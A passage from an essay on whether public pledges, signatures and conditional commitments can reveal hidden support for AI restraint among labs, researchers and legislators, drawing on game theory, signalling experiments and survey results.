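The Mexican result is less secure than a fully randomised one, because the hilly terrain determined who could hear the loudspeaker. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the meeting, and those that did may have talked about the programme afterwards. Being invited to the public meeting also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline than being given the CD did, possibly because it gave them a clearer idea of how common violence was. An event to celebrate support for AI restraint could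 similarly remind people how little restraint there had been so far.

### Rituals, conversations and hints

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) argued that public rituals solve coordination problems by creating common knowledge. Even the way people stand can help create it. *Beyond unison*, a paper on making music together, points out that people in a circle can each see that everyone is visible to everyone else.

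Chwe also modelled what happens when people have only private conversations. Suppose four officials, A, B, C and D, will each speak out if at least two others do, and each knows the intentions only of those he talks to. A and C each talk to B and D, but A and C don't talk to each other, and neither do B and D. A knows that B and D are willing, which makes enough people, but he doesn't know whether C is. If C were a firm opponent, B would know of only one willing colleague, A, and would stay silent. A therefore can't rely on B, or on D for the same reason. All four are in this position, so nobody speaks.

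Now suppose A talks to C instead of D. There are still four conversations, but A, B and C all talk to one another. Each knows that the other two are willing and that they know it too, so all three speak. A series of one-to-one calls between chief executives could fail in the same way, even if a single three-way call would succeed.

Pinker (2025), in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, uses common knowledge to explain, among other things, political power, financial bubbles and why people avoid saying what they mean. The Next Big Idea Club's *From Game Theory to Gossip* gives his reading of "The Emperor's New Clothes". The boy tells the crowd only what they can already see, but once he has spoken, each person knows that everyone else has seen it too, and they can laugh at the emperor.

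A hint passes on a message without making it common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Pinker and James Lee asked people about a man who invites a colleague to his apartment. If he only hinted at what he wanted, people became less certain with each further level of what she thought he thought, but they stayed certain at every level if he asked her outright. When Hassabis said he was open to a pause, and Amodei said he would "figure something out" with him, a rival could guess what they meant but would have had more trouble knowing whether they expected him to act on it.

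In its review, the Sunday Times (2025) complained that Pinker's book leaves the nature of common knowledge "impressionistic". This vagueness matters here because common knowledge can support a bad outcome as easily as a good one. The labs all know they are racing, and each knows that the others know it. Publicity helps restraint only if it gives the labs a reason to expect something other than a race.

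### A poll, a leak and a ceremony

Suppose ministers from ten countries answer a confidential poll and eight favour AI restraint. The pollster sends each minister the result in a private letter. All ten now know the figure, but none can be sure the others received it. A single email listing all ten addresses would be better, because each could see who else had been sent it, though not who had read it.

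If a major newspaper then publishes the result, each minister can assume that nearly all the others have seen it. But he doesn't know which eight were in favour, and any of them can say that the leak is false or that he answered differently. Also, no minister has chosen to let the others rely on his answer. A public signing ceremony changes all this, because the ministers watch one another sign the same text and nobody can later claim not to have known who was there.

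The difference can decide whether two of the willing ministers act. Suppose they face a stag hunt in which each gets 10 if both act, 0 if he acts alone and 6 if he holds back, so acting is the better choice only if he sees more than a 60% chance that the other will act. Suppose also that each thinks the other, if fully informed, would have a 65% chance of acting. After the private letter, he sees only a 30% chance that the other has received the result, so the chance that the other will act is about 20%. After the leak, he is 95% sure that the other has seen the story and 90% sure that the other, having seen it, believes it, which gives about 56%. After the ceremony he has neither doubt, so the chance is the full 65%, which is above the threshold. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a few small doubts can keep two willing governments from acting on a poll they have both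 read.

### What a conditional pledge adds

Any prominent public statement can create common knowledge. John Schulman said that *Pacing the Frontier* helped to establish common knowledge of the possible need for coordination mechanisms, but this left open what any lab would do. If all five chief executives in the earlier stag hunt publicly said together that they favoured restraint, their wishes would become common knowledge, but each would still have to guess whether the others were reassured enough to act.

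A conditional pledge can remove much of this guesswork, because it states how the signer will respond to the others. Suppose each chief executive signs the sentence "I will stop training larger models on 1 March if at least three other labs sign". Once four have signed in public, they all know what each has promised to do and when, and each knows that the others know it. In Lewis's account, people who follow a convention have common knowledge that they all intend to follow the same solution, which is more than knowing that a good solution exists. The pledge also specifies the kind of restraint. Without that detail, labs that all support "pacing" might mean a limit on computing power, a delay before release or more outside testing, and each could wait for the others to begin.

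How much a conditional pledge adds depends on its wording and the payoffs. If every leader publicly promises to pause once the others have paused, it becomes common knowledge that they are all waiting for one another to go first. In a prisoner's dilemma, a public signing also makes everyone aware that each signer would gain by breaking the pledge, and that the others know this too.

Publicity also makes a refusal harder to ignore. If only four of the five chief executives attend the ceremony, each of the four knows that the others noticed the absence. If they conclude that the fifth lab will race regardless, they will need to be much surer of one another's restraint to maintain their own. An organiser could reduce this risk by collecting signatures in confidence and holding the ceremony only after the trigger is met. If the attempt failed, no public refusal would discourage the leaders who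 had signed from trying again.

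## What a signature and a pledge count reveal

After a public signing ceremony, every leader knows who signed and knows that the others know it too, but still has to judge whether each signer meant it. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that in some games an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". In these games, each player wants the others to cooperate whatever he does himself, so he promises to cooperate whether or not he means to.

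### Promises that a cheat would also make

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains Aumann's example with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. If both hunt the stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If Artemis hunts the stag alone, she gets nothing, while Calliope gets 8 because she has all the rabbits to herself. A rabbit hunter therefore gets 1 more when the other hunts the stag than when both hunt rabbits. So even if Artemis has decided to hunt rabbits, she would like Calliope to expect her to hunt the stag.

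Farrell and Rabin use two tests for whether to believe a message about what the speaker plans to do. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two friends want to eat together and one says she is going to a particular restaurant, her message passes both tests. Artemis's promise is self-committing but not self-signalling, because she would want it believed even if she didn't plan to keep it.

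In the original five-lab stag hunt, a lab that meant to race gained nothing by misleading the others. Suppose racing yields 8 instead of 6 when at least three other labs restrain, because the racing lab wins some of their customers. Joint restraint still yields 10, so the game is still a stag hunt, but a lab that means to race now has a reason to mislead the others.

| Payoff from racing while at least three others restrain | Is a promise to restrain self-committing? | What a lab that will race gains by lying |
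|---|---|---|
| 6 (original stag hunt) | Yes | Nothing |
| 8 (Aumann's kind of stag hunt) | Yes | 2 |
| 12 (prisoner's dilemma) | No | 6 |

Real labs and governments are unlikely to be in the first row. If its rivals stopped, a lab or government that is ahead would keep its lead more easily, and one that is behind would have time to catch up. Either might sign "I will pause if three others sign" and keep building, because its signature could be the one that makes the others stop.

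Farrell and Rabin also discuss an offer much like a conditional pledge, in which one of two competing firms tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If the firms will compete for years, and each would return to full production after being cheated, then each does best by keeping the bargain as long as its rival does. But a firm that planned to cheat would make the same offer, since it would profit from the rival's cut until the rival noticed. The offer is self-signalling only if a firm that cheats ends up sufficiently worse off than it would have been with no deal. A lab would have a similar reason not to sign falsely if the rivals it betrayed would then race harder than before.

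Antitrust law nevertheless discourages such talk between competitors, which suggests that lawmakers don't think it is empty. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talking would make the two hunters a good deal more likely to hunt the stag together.

### Testing promises in the laboratory

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's argument on 160 volunteers in Manchester. In one game, the safe choice paid the same whatever the opponent did, as in the original five-lab stag hunt. In the other, it paid more if the opponent took the risk of cooperating, as in Aumann's example. In half the sessions, both players announced their intentions before choosing. When both said they would cooperate, players in the first game did so more than 96% of the time, compared with less than half the time in the second.

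In Aumann's game, the announcements also increased the share of rounds in which only one player cooperated, from 27% to 47%. For AI labs, that would mean more cases of one lab holding back while its rival raced ahead.

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, got a very different result in Barcelona with three versions of Aumann's game. Cooperating was worthwhile only if a player was at least about 67% to 88% sure that the other would cooperate, depending on the version. Only one player in each pair sent a message, by ticking a box. Of the senders who promised to cooperate, 94% did so, and 94% of the people who received that promise cooperated too. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, only about one sender in ten kept the promise, so ticking a box did not make people feel bound to keep their word in every game.

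Charness then reversed the order. Senders chose their action before writing their message, and everyone knew this. After a promise to cooperate, senders and receivers together cooperated only slightly more than half the time. Of the six groups of players, two cooperated nearly all the time, two soon almost stopped cooperating and two stayed mixed.

| Game | Both cooperated without messages | Both cooperated with messages |
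|---|---|---|
| No gain from lying (Clark and colleagues) | 2% | 70% |
| Gain from lying (Clark and colleagues) | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Gain from lying, message before action (Charness) | Under 20% | 86% |
| Gain from lying, message after action (Charness) | Under 20% | 38% |

In standard game theory, it shouldn't matter whether the sender talks or acts first, because the sender has the same reasons to lie either way. *Timing of messages and the Aumann conjecture* (2013) explains why the order mattered in the experiment by treating the sender as two selves, one who talks and one who acts. In that model, the message can be informative only if the talking self goes first. An AI lab that has already bought the hardware for its next model and set a training date is like a sender who has already acted. If the experimental result carries over, a pledge deserves more trust when the signers have not yet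 made their plans.

Charness suggests several reasons why the Manchester players trusted each other less. Two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, people may trust paper more than a computer screen, and the two sets of students may have differed. A mass pledge resembles the Manchester design in that everybody promises something to everybody else.

In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström later studied one-way messages in eight games. People used the messages both to coordinate and to deceive, and the messages significantly affected what others believed. If Aumann meant that people ignore such promises, he was wrong. But because such promises influence beliefs, people also have a reason to sign falsely.

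### Why people sign, and why some refuse

People can sign the same sentence for very different reasons.

| Reason for signing | Likely behaviour once enough others have signed |
|---|---|
| Sincerely wants joint restraint | Holds back |
| Expects that too few others will ever sign | Looks for a way out |
| Wants a reputation for responsibility | Holds back while people are watching |
| Feels pressure from colleagues or an employer | Depends on whether the pressure lasts |
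| Hopes that competitors will slow down | Races |

The second reason, which applies only to conditional pledges, is that a company may sign for the publicity because it doubts the pledge will take effect. Suppose a company would lose 100 by pausing and gains 2 in good publicity by signing. Even if it intends to keep its word, it will sign whenever it sees less than a 2% chance that the pledge will take effect. A chief executive who thought the San Francisco marchers' worldwide trigger was almost impossible to meet could therefore agree to it at almost no risk. A trigger of four labs out of six would make his signature better evidence that he wanted a pause, although it might also deter some sincere supporters. Governments' conditional offers to one another have the same weakness until someone tests them.

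Refusing such an undemanding pledge is more informative than signing it. Someone who won't sign a pledge that will probably never take effect either strongly opposes a pause or fears some other consequence of signing, such as angering investors.

But someone who refuses may be less determined to race than someone who agrees. *Arms Races and Negotiations* describes an equilibrium with three kinds of leader. The "very tough" leader always arms, the "normal" one arms only if almost sure that his opponent will, and the "fairly tough" one wants to do whatever his opponent does. The normal and very tough leaders both send a peaceful message, because it gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed opponent. The fairly tough leader sends an aggressive message because he cares most about matching his opponent's choice. The message makes his opponent more likely to arm, but it removes the doubt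 about what the opponent will do.

If AI leaders behaved like this, the signers would include both the most sincere supporters and the most determined racers, and some of those who refused to sign would be willing to follow a general pause. But the model has other equilibria, including one in which everybody ignores the messages.

The paper's historical examples include both sincere and insincere peaceful messages. In 1935, Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's. The British knew they could not easily measure Hitler's real military strength, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. He never intended to respect the treaties he signed. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere in 1963, when they signed a successful treaty banning some nuclear tests. Both sides signed in each case, so the signatures alone could not have shown whether a country was sincere.

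### Eighty-four signatures or forty-two

An invented example shows how much insincere signatures can distort a pledge count. An organiser asks 100 actors, such as labs, ministries or individual leaders, to sign a conditional pledge. Forty are sincere and would hold back if enough others did. The other 60 would race regardless. Signing has no downside, so 90% of the sincere actors sign, and so do 80% of the rest. The list then has 36 sincere signers and 48 insincere ones.

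The organiser now requires every signatory to admit inspectors immediately and let them examine its computing hardware and training records at any time. The sincere actors sign at the same rate as before, but only 10% of the others do.

| | Costless pledge | Pledge with inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere signers | 36 | 36 |
| Insincere signers | 48 | 6 |
| Pledge count | 84 | 42 |
| Chance that a signer is sincere | 43% | 86% |
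| Chance that a non-signer is sincere | 25% | 7% |

The number of sincere signers is the same, though a newspaper might report that support had halved. Before anyone signs, a randomly chosen actor has a 40% chance of being sincere. Signing the pledge without inspection raises that chance to only 43%, while signing the pledge with inspection raises it to more than 80%.

An outsider doesn't know that 40 actors are sincere and must estimate the number from the count. With the costless pledge, the count would be 80 if nobody were sincere and 90 if everybody were. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often the outsider assumes insincere actors sign. If he assumed that 75% of them sign instead of 80%, a count of 84 would imply 60 sincere actors. Assuming 82% would imply only 25. With inspection, the count could be anywhere from 10 to 90, so a similar mistake matters much less. If he assumed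 that 5% or 15% of insincere actors sign instead of 10%, a count of 42 would imply about 44 or 36 sincere actors.

The false signatures could also bring the pledge into force too early. With a trigger of 60 signatures, the costless pledge would take effect, but only 36 actors would hold back, each of whom had agreed to do so only if at least 59 others did too. The pledge with inspection, with only 42 signatures, would not take effect, so nobody would have to hold back. With a trigger of 40, it would take effect, and at least 36 of its 42 signers would keep it.

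### Making a false promise expensive

Inspection helps in the example because it deters only the insincere. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives the general rule for governments that want to show peaceful intentions. A credible signal has to disadvantage a dishonest sender, but it need not disadvantage an honest one. The most prominent signals of peaceful intent usually disadvantage both, because they leave the sender more vulnerable. Honest governments therefore hesitate to send them, so a dishonest government that holds back looks like a cautious honest one.

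A sincere lab might refuse inspection because it fears its methods will leak to a rival. If only half of the 40 sincere actors accepted inspection, the count would fall to 26. There would still be a 77% chance that a given signer was sincere, but 20 sincere actors would be missing from the list.

The organiser could reassure them by delaying the inspections until enough actors had signed. But then an insincere actor who expected the pledge to fail could sign without ever admitting an inspector, and the count would become less reliable again.

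*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) finds a similar problem in a model of two groups that repeatedly face a stag hunt. Members of a group can make a sacrifice to send a reassuring message. If the sacrifice is too small, hostile groups copy the message until it means little, and if the sacrifice is too large, nobody sends the message. Even when the sacrifice is somewhere in between, some hostile groups make it, so the receiver is only just willing to cooperate.

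The kind of cost matters as well as its size. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies costs by when senders incur them and whether they depend on the senders' later actions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this classification to AI in 2023. The examples of sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs below are based on its suggestions.

| Kind of cost | When the signer pays | Example |
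|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start, with no refund | Building facilities to test AI models |
| Tied hands | Only on breaking the promise | Embarrassment after a public commitment |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing inspection of data centres |
| Reducible | At the start, but keeping the promise recovers some of it | A deposit that the organiser returns |

Embedding outside evaluators in a company, an idea Anthropic took up in 2026, would mostly be an instalment cost. Most signatures on open letters carry only tied-hands costs. In Quek's experiments, large sunk, tied-hands or instalment costs made a signal more believable than a costless one, but small ones did not. Only reducible costs helped even when they were small. This suggests that a modest deposit might make an AI pledge more believable than a modest risk of embarrassment would, though Quek did not test pledges about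 AI.

A fixed penalty for breaking a promise may become too small to deter a government if the gain from breaking it grows. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. This kind of restraint differs from slowing development but raises the same problem of trust. An aggressive government could promise restraint, then break its word once it had an overwhelming advantage. If AI had made it enormously rich by then, a fine that looks crippling today might seem trivial. American voters also might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country had gained from it.

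Patell and Guest also point out that a government's intentions can change after it has sent the signal, because new people take office or those already in office change their minds. Similarly, a chief executive's honest signature is weaker evidence of what a company will do if its board may replace him before the pledge takes effect. Requiring signers to renew the pledge every few months would at least show which of them still meant it.

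### How AI companies have treated earlier signatures

No AI company has yet had to honour a pledge to pause because its rivals had paused too. But companies have signed other voluntary promises, and some have been in place long enough to check. In 2023 and 2024 the White House persuaded 16 companies to make eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised.

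Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to copy it, and 11 of the 16 scored zero in that area. Earlier signers tended to score higher, so the date of a signature may be worth recording alongside the name. But signing early may not explain the higher scores, because the first group included several of the biggest developers, and some of the promises suited them better than they suited the companies that signed later.

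Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, so a company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It may, for example, have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. A company with a high score might have done the same things without signing. Monitoring would have made it easier to tell whether companies kept their promises and whether signing changed what they did, but the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments.

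The commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul are closer to a pledge to stop. Twenty companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. They also promised to publish safety frameworks containing those limits. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signers. Publishing a document is much easier than halting a profitable project, so an outsider has reason to doubt that all 20 would keep the harder promise.

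Published frameworks can also contain very weak promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on whether they had a policy of halting development when their safeguards were inadequate. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. Under xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". A company can keep that promise without ever shutting anything down. If signers of a pledge on AI restraint could write their own terms, such promises would count the same as much stricter ones.

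### What the total leaves out

Even if every signature were sincere, a pledge count would omit much of what a leader needs to know before acting on it. Suppose two campaigns each seek signatures at five labs and collect 42. In one, all five chief executives sign along with 37 researchers. In the other, 42 junior researchers at a single lab sign. The first list could start a pause, while the second mainly shows the signers that some of their colleagues agree with them. Who didn't sign may matter most, since one lab's refusal to stop can make the other four unwilling to stop.

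A count also hides how many others each signer needed. If the trigger is 50 signatures, someone who would act with ten others looks the same as someone who needs all 49. Someone who needs 60 doesn't sign, so he looks like an opponent. The organiser could ask each signer how many others he needs, as in the sealed-envelope scheme, and publish how many people would act at each level of support. Readers would then see how close the group was to acting and which people needed only a little more encouragement.

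The total also doesn't show how strongly people feel. One signer might resign if his company broke the pledge, while another might forget about it in a week. A few signers with strong feelings can matter more than many with weak ones, because somebody has to be willing to act first. It is more useful to ask people what they would give up, as the proposed walkout pledge does, than to ask how much they care.

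A count means little unless readers know how many people had the chance to sign. The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would be nearly everyone in a workforce of 1,500 but a small minority in one of 50,000. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, hesitated or never seen the statement. If organisers approach their friends first, a high rate of agreement is better evidence of those friends' views than of the rest of the company's. A random sample of 200 employees would better show what the workforce wants than 1,386 voluntary signatures.

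### When few people sign

Suppose that 14 of the 100 officials in a ministry sign a named pledge to pause AI development. Perhaps 70 officials support a pause, but four in five of them are too afraid to sign. Or perhaps only 20 support it, and 14 of those sign. The count is the same in both cases, so a colleague who thought them equally likely before seeing it should still think so afterward. But if he mistakes the number of signers for the number of supporters, he will conclude that the other 86 officials don't support a pause.

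People may also refuse a pledge because of its wording. Peter Wildeford's remark that signers of *Pacing the Frontier* "don't want a pause" suggests that many people who favour a slower pace would refuse a pledge to stop. Others might accept a three-month pause but not an indefinite one, and a lab might refuse only because of an inspection clause. Yoder describes a similar problem between governments, which often can't tell which issue made another government refuse to cooperate. A hostile government exploits this by blaming its refusal on an issue that matters little to the other side.

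An organiser could distinguish between these explanations by randomly giving officials different versions of the pledge. The percentages below are invented to show the pattern to look for.

| Share who sign | Mainly fear | Mainly wording | Mainly opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named pledge to pause | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Anonymous pledge to pause | 65% | 16% | 16% |
| Anonymous pledge to slow down | 70% | 65% | 20% |

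Anonymity makes signing less risky, so part of the rise from 14% to 65% could come from people with little commitment. But anonymous signers also gain no reputation for responsibility, which removes one reason to sign insincerely. The organiser could check how committed they are by asking them to promise time or money.

If the count is low because people are afraid, publishing it can make them more afraid. An official who would speak out with 40 others may have assumed he had them, but a published count of 14 would make him think he was wrong. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, a public record of one failed attempt at reconciliation can leave two groups permanently distrustful, even if neither is hostile, while a public success can lead to lasting peace. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend public pledges where audiences will respond to a single success by trusting each other, and private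 contacts otherwise. The groups in the model remember very little and have few ways to recover from a bad impression, so real failures are probably less permanent.

Keeping a low count secret avoids discouraging supporters. But if campaigners publish only the counts that look good, readers will learn to treat silence as failure, and they won't know how many failed attempts went unreported. It would be more honest to collect signatures in a secret deposit and announce the number required for publication before anybody signs. Silence would then show only that fewer than that number had signed, and supporters could still hope that the campaign had come close.

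## Is there hidden support for AI restraint?

Both hidden support and plain opposition would produce a low pledge count, so the case for hidden support needs other evidence. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, offered some in May 2023, just after his organisation published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) quotes him calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Hendrycks added that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

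### Company leaders

Hendrycks claimed that people hid their worries and that their colleagues underestimated how common those worries were. More than 350 people signed, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected scientists in the field, also signed. He had left Google that month so he could speak more freely about the dangers. So at least some people had been holding back because of their jobs.

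But people can worry about extinction without wanting AI restraint. The statement was 22 words long and named no policy, because Hendrycks thought a list of 30 interventions would dilute the message. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Few of them worked at the leading labs. Junior employees may have been afraid to sign a letter against their employer's main project, but fear is a less likely explanation for chief executives, who were willing to sign the statement about extinction. The simpler explanation is that they were worried and still didn't want a pause.

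Some critics doubted that the leaders were even worried. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the leaders were bluffing, like someone who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight. If these critics were right, the leaders exaggerated their concern, which is the opposite of hiding support for restraint.

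Whatever their motives, the leaders made their concern public in May 2023, and each could see the others' names on the list. But the list didn't show whether any of them would agree to slow down, or on what terms.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

The best evidence on whether AI researchers misjudge one another's views dates from before ChatGPT. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of about 30 statements, then guessed what percentage of the field's active researchers would agree, choosing from five 20-point ranges. The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Nearly three-quarters of the 327 worked at universities.

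| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |

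The researchers judged their colleagues' views fairly well on the questions closest to AI restraint. 58% thought AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field, and the guesses were split in much the same way. 41% thought governments should regulate NLP systems, and the average guess was accurate. However, 31% guessed that fewer than one in five of their colleagues favoured regulation. Others must have guessed too high, so an accurate average can hide many people who think their side is much smaller than it is. If supporters of regulation were among those who guessed lowest, publishing the true share could have encouraged them.

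The researchers' largest error was about scaling, which means building bigger models with more data and computing power. They thought nearly half of their colleagues believed it could solve almost everything, but only 17% did. Some of this gap may be guesswork, since a respondent with no idea would probably have picked the middle range. But guesswork can't explain all the errors. About half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, which models built by scaling alone do not have. Picking the middle range would have been about right for that view, yet the average guess was at least 12 points too low. The researchers had evidently overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm for scaling.

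That does not show hidden support for AI restraint, even though limiting the largest training runs is one obvious way to slow development.

 

Respondents who said the field focused too much on scale were less likely to think language models could understand language. Many of them probably saw scaling as a scientific dead end, and people who expect bigger models to disappoint have little reason to want a pause.

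The guesses are also a reason to distrust people who say they know what their field thinks. The 5% of respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were off by an average of 20.9 points, more than any other group.

### What researchers have said since

Newer surveys are larger, but they mostly ask about worries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024 from researchers around the world, 77% of whom worked at universities or research organisations. When asked an open question about their biggest worry, only 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The speed of development was the biggest worry for 1.6%, and 1% were most worried that progress might stall. Most respondents (87%) thought the benefits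 of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

An earlier survey seems to point the other way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023, researchers put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as forecasters, and point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. But the two results are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction can still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the 2024 answers, also notes that more people worried about controlling advanced AI than about extinction itself.

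Both surveys also asked about the pace of development. In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity's future. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether people should develop AI as quickly as possible, and researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to agree. Researchers' worries alone don't reliably predict their views on pace. Someone who mainly fears malicious use might want to slow development, while someone who fears extinction might oppose a pause because he expects less careful developers to catch up. O'Donovan and colleagues also think that a few powerful voices have made existential risk look more prominent among researchers than it is, which could be awkward for campaigners. If researchers have the same impression of their colleagues, an accurate count of worried researchers could be lower than they expect.

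In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| When to build AGI | All respondents | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible | 23% | 23% | 36% |
| Soon, but not as fast as possible | 28% | 28% | 29% |
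| Eventually, but not soon | 42% | 40% | 29% |
| Never | 7% | 9% | 7% |

Almost exactly half wanted to wait or never build it. These experts look divided, and if they know it, a pledge would reveal little. The industry column covers only 18 people, and just 10% of those Field contacted replied, so the figures could be quite inaccurate. The answers also show that general concern about risk is weak evidence of someone's views on policy. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

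Interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 help to explain the combination. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report them in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of the researchers ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet the group was split on red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if a system crosses them. One lab researcher said that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another thought that banning a capability in advance might do harm, because it could turn out not to be very dangerous. Almost all of them favoured transparency rules. These researchers shared a worry but openly disagreed about what to do, which is different from wanting restraint and hiding it.

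The interviews did find people staying silent, but mainly in universities. A doctoral student said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Researchers at the labs said that their leaders raised the subject themselves and encouraged staff to discuss it. People in the labs, where a slowdown would have to happen, should therefore be more aware of their colleagues' worries than academics are. But employees who can freely discuss the danger may still be afraid to say that their company should stop.

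Interviewees generally reported that their colleagues thought as they did. Field and colleagues took this as a sign of wider institutional views, but the interviewees may also have been projecting their own views, since nobody checked with the colleagues. The sample was also not random. Invitations went to 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal networks and recommendations. One participant, a professor from China, said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies just wanted to make money from AI. If that impression is accurate, a pledge would reveal less hidden support in China than in California.

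### Legislators who praise a book in private

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has given the best-known account of hidden concern among politicians. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. Before it came out, Soares reported in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that some members of Congress had praised the book privately but would not yet endorse it publicly.

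Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years. This is a good example of pluralistic ignorance, because the guests had watered down their message for someone whose worries went beyond the ones they voiced.

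It is harder to say how common such officials are. Soares doesn't say how many members praised the book, and most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment. Politicians who agree to dine with him or read his book are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues are. He says people often raise another objection, that the officials were only telling supporters what they wanted to hear.

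Politeness can make praise weak evidence of agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the members who read the book agreed with it, and that 90% of those who agreed would praise it to the author, as would 60% of the others out of courtesy. Then only 27% of the members who praised the book would agree with it. A member's refusal to endorse it publicly would not settle whether they think AI is dangerous, because they might think so without accepting a book whose title says that everyone will die.

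Soares had more success with national security professionals. He approached about seven, and five gave strong praise that he could use. He takes this as evidence that people respond well to blunt warnings. It may also mean that people who don't have to win elections find it easier to be frank.

Some politicians have spoken publicly about the danger. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes American politicians of both parties, including one who called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress, still only about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. The growth could mean that members who were already worried have become less afraid to speak, as Kuran's theory would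 predict. It could equally mean that more members have learned about the problem.

British evidence suggests that politicians' support depends a great deal on learning about the issue. ControlAI, a campaign group, meets legislators and asks them to sign a statement about the dangers of advanced AI. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the group had held more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026, and 125 British parliamentarians had signed, including 32 from the devolved legislatures. Among politicians who had not supported the cause before a meeting, about 48.5% signed.

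Legislators who sign after a briefing on the risks may have already held this view privately but been afraid to express it, or they may have never considered the subject and been persuaded on the spot. The briefing would do little for the first group, although hearing which colleagues had already signed might reassure them. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* supports the second explanation, since it says many lawmakers did not know about superintelligence a year earlier. But it also reports that lawmakers' public statements brought in others whom the group had never contacted, as would happen if people were waiting for others to speak first. The signing rate may make the campaign look more effective than it is, because legislators who accept a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who don't.

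### Organisations that leave out their main worry

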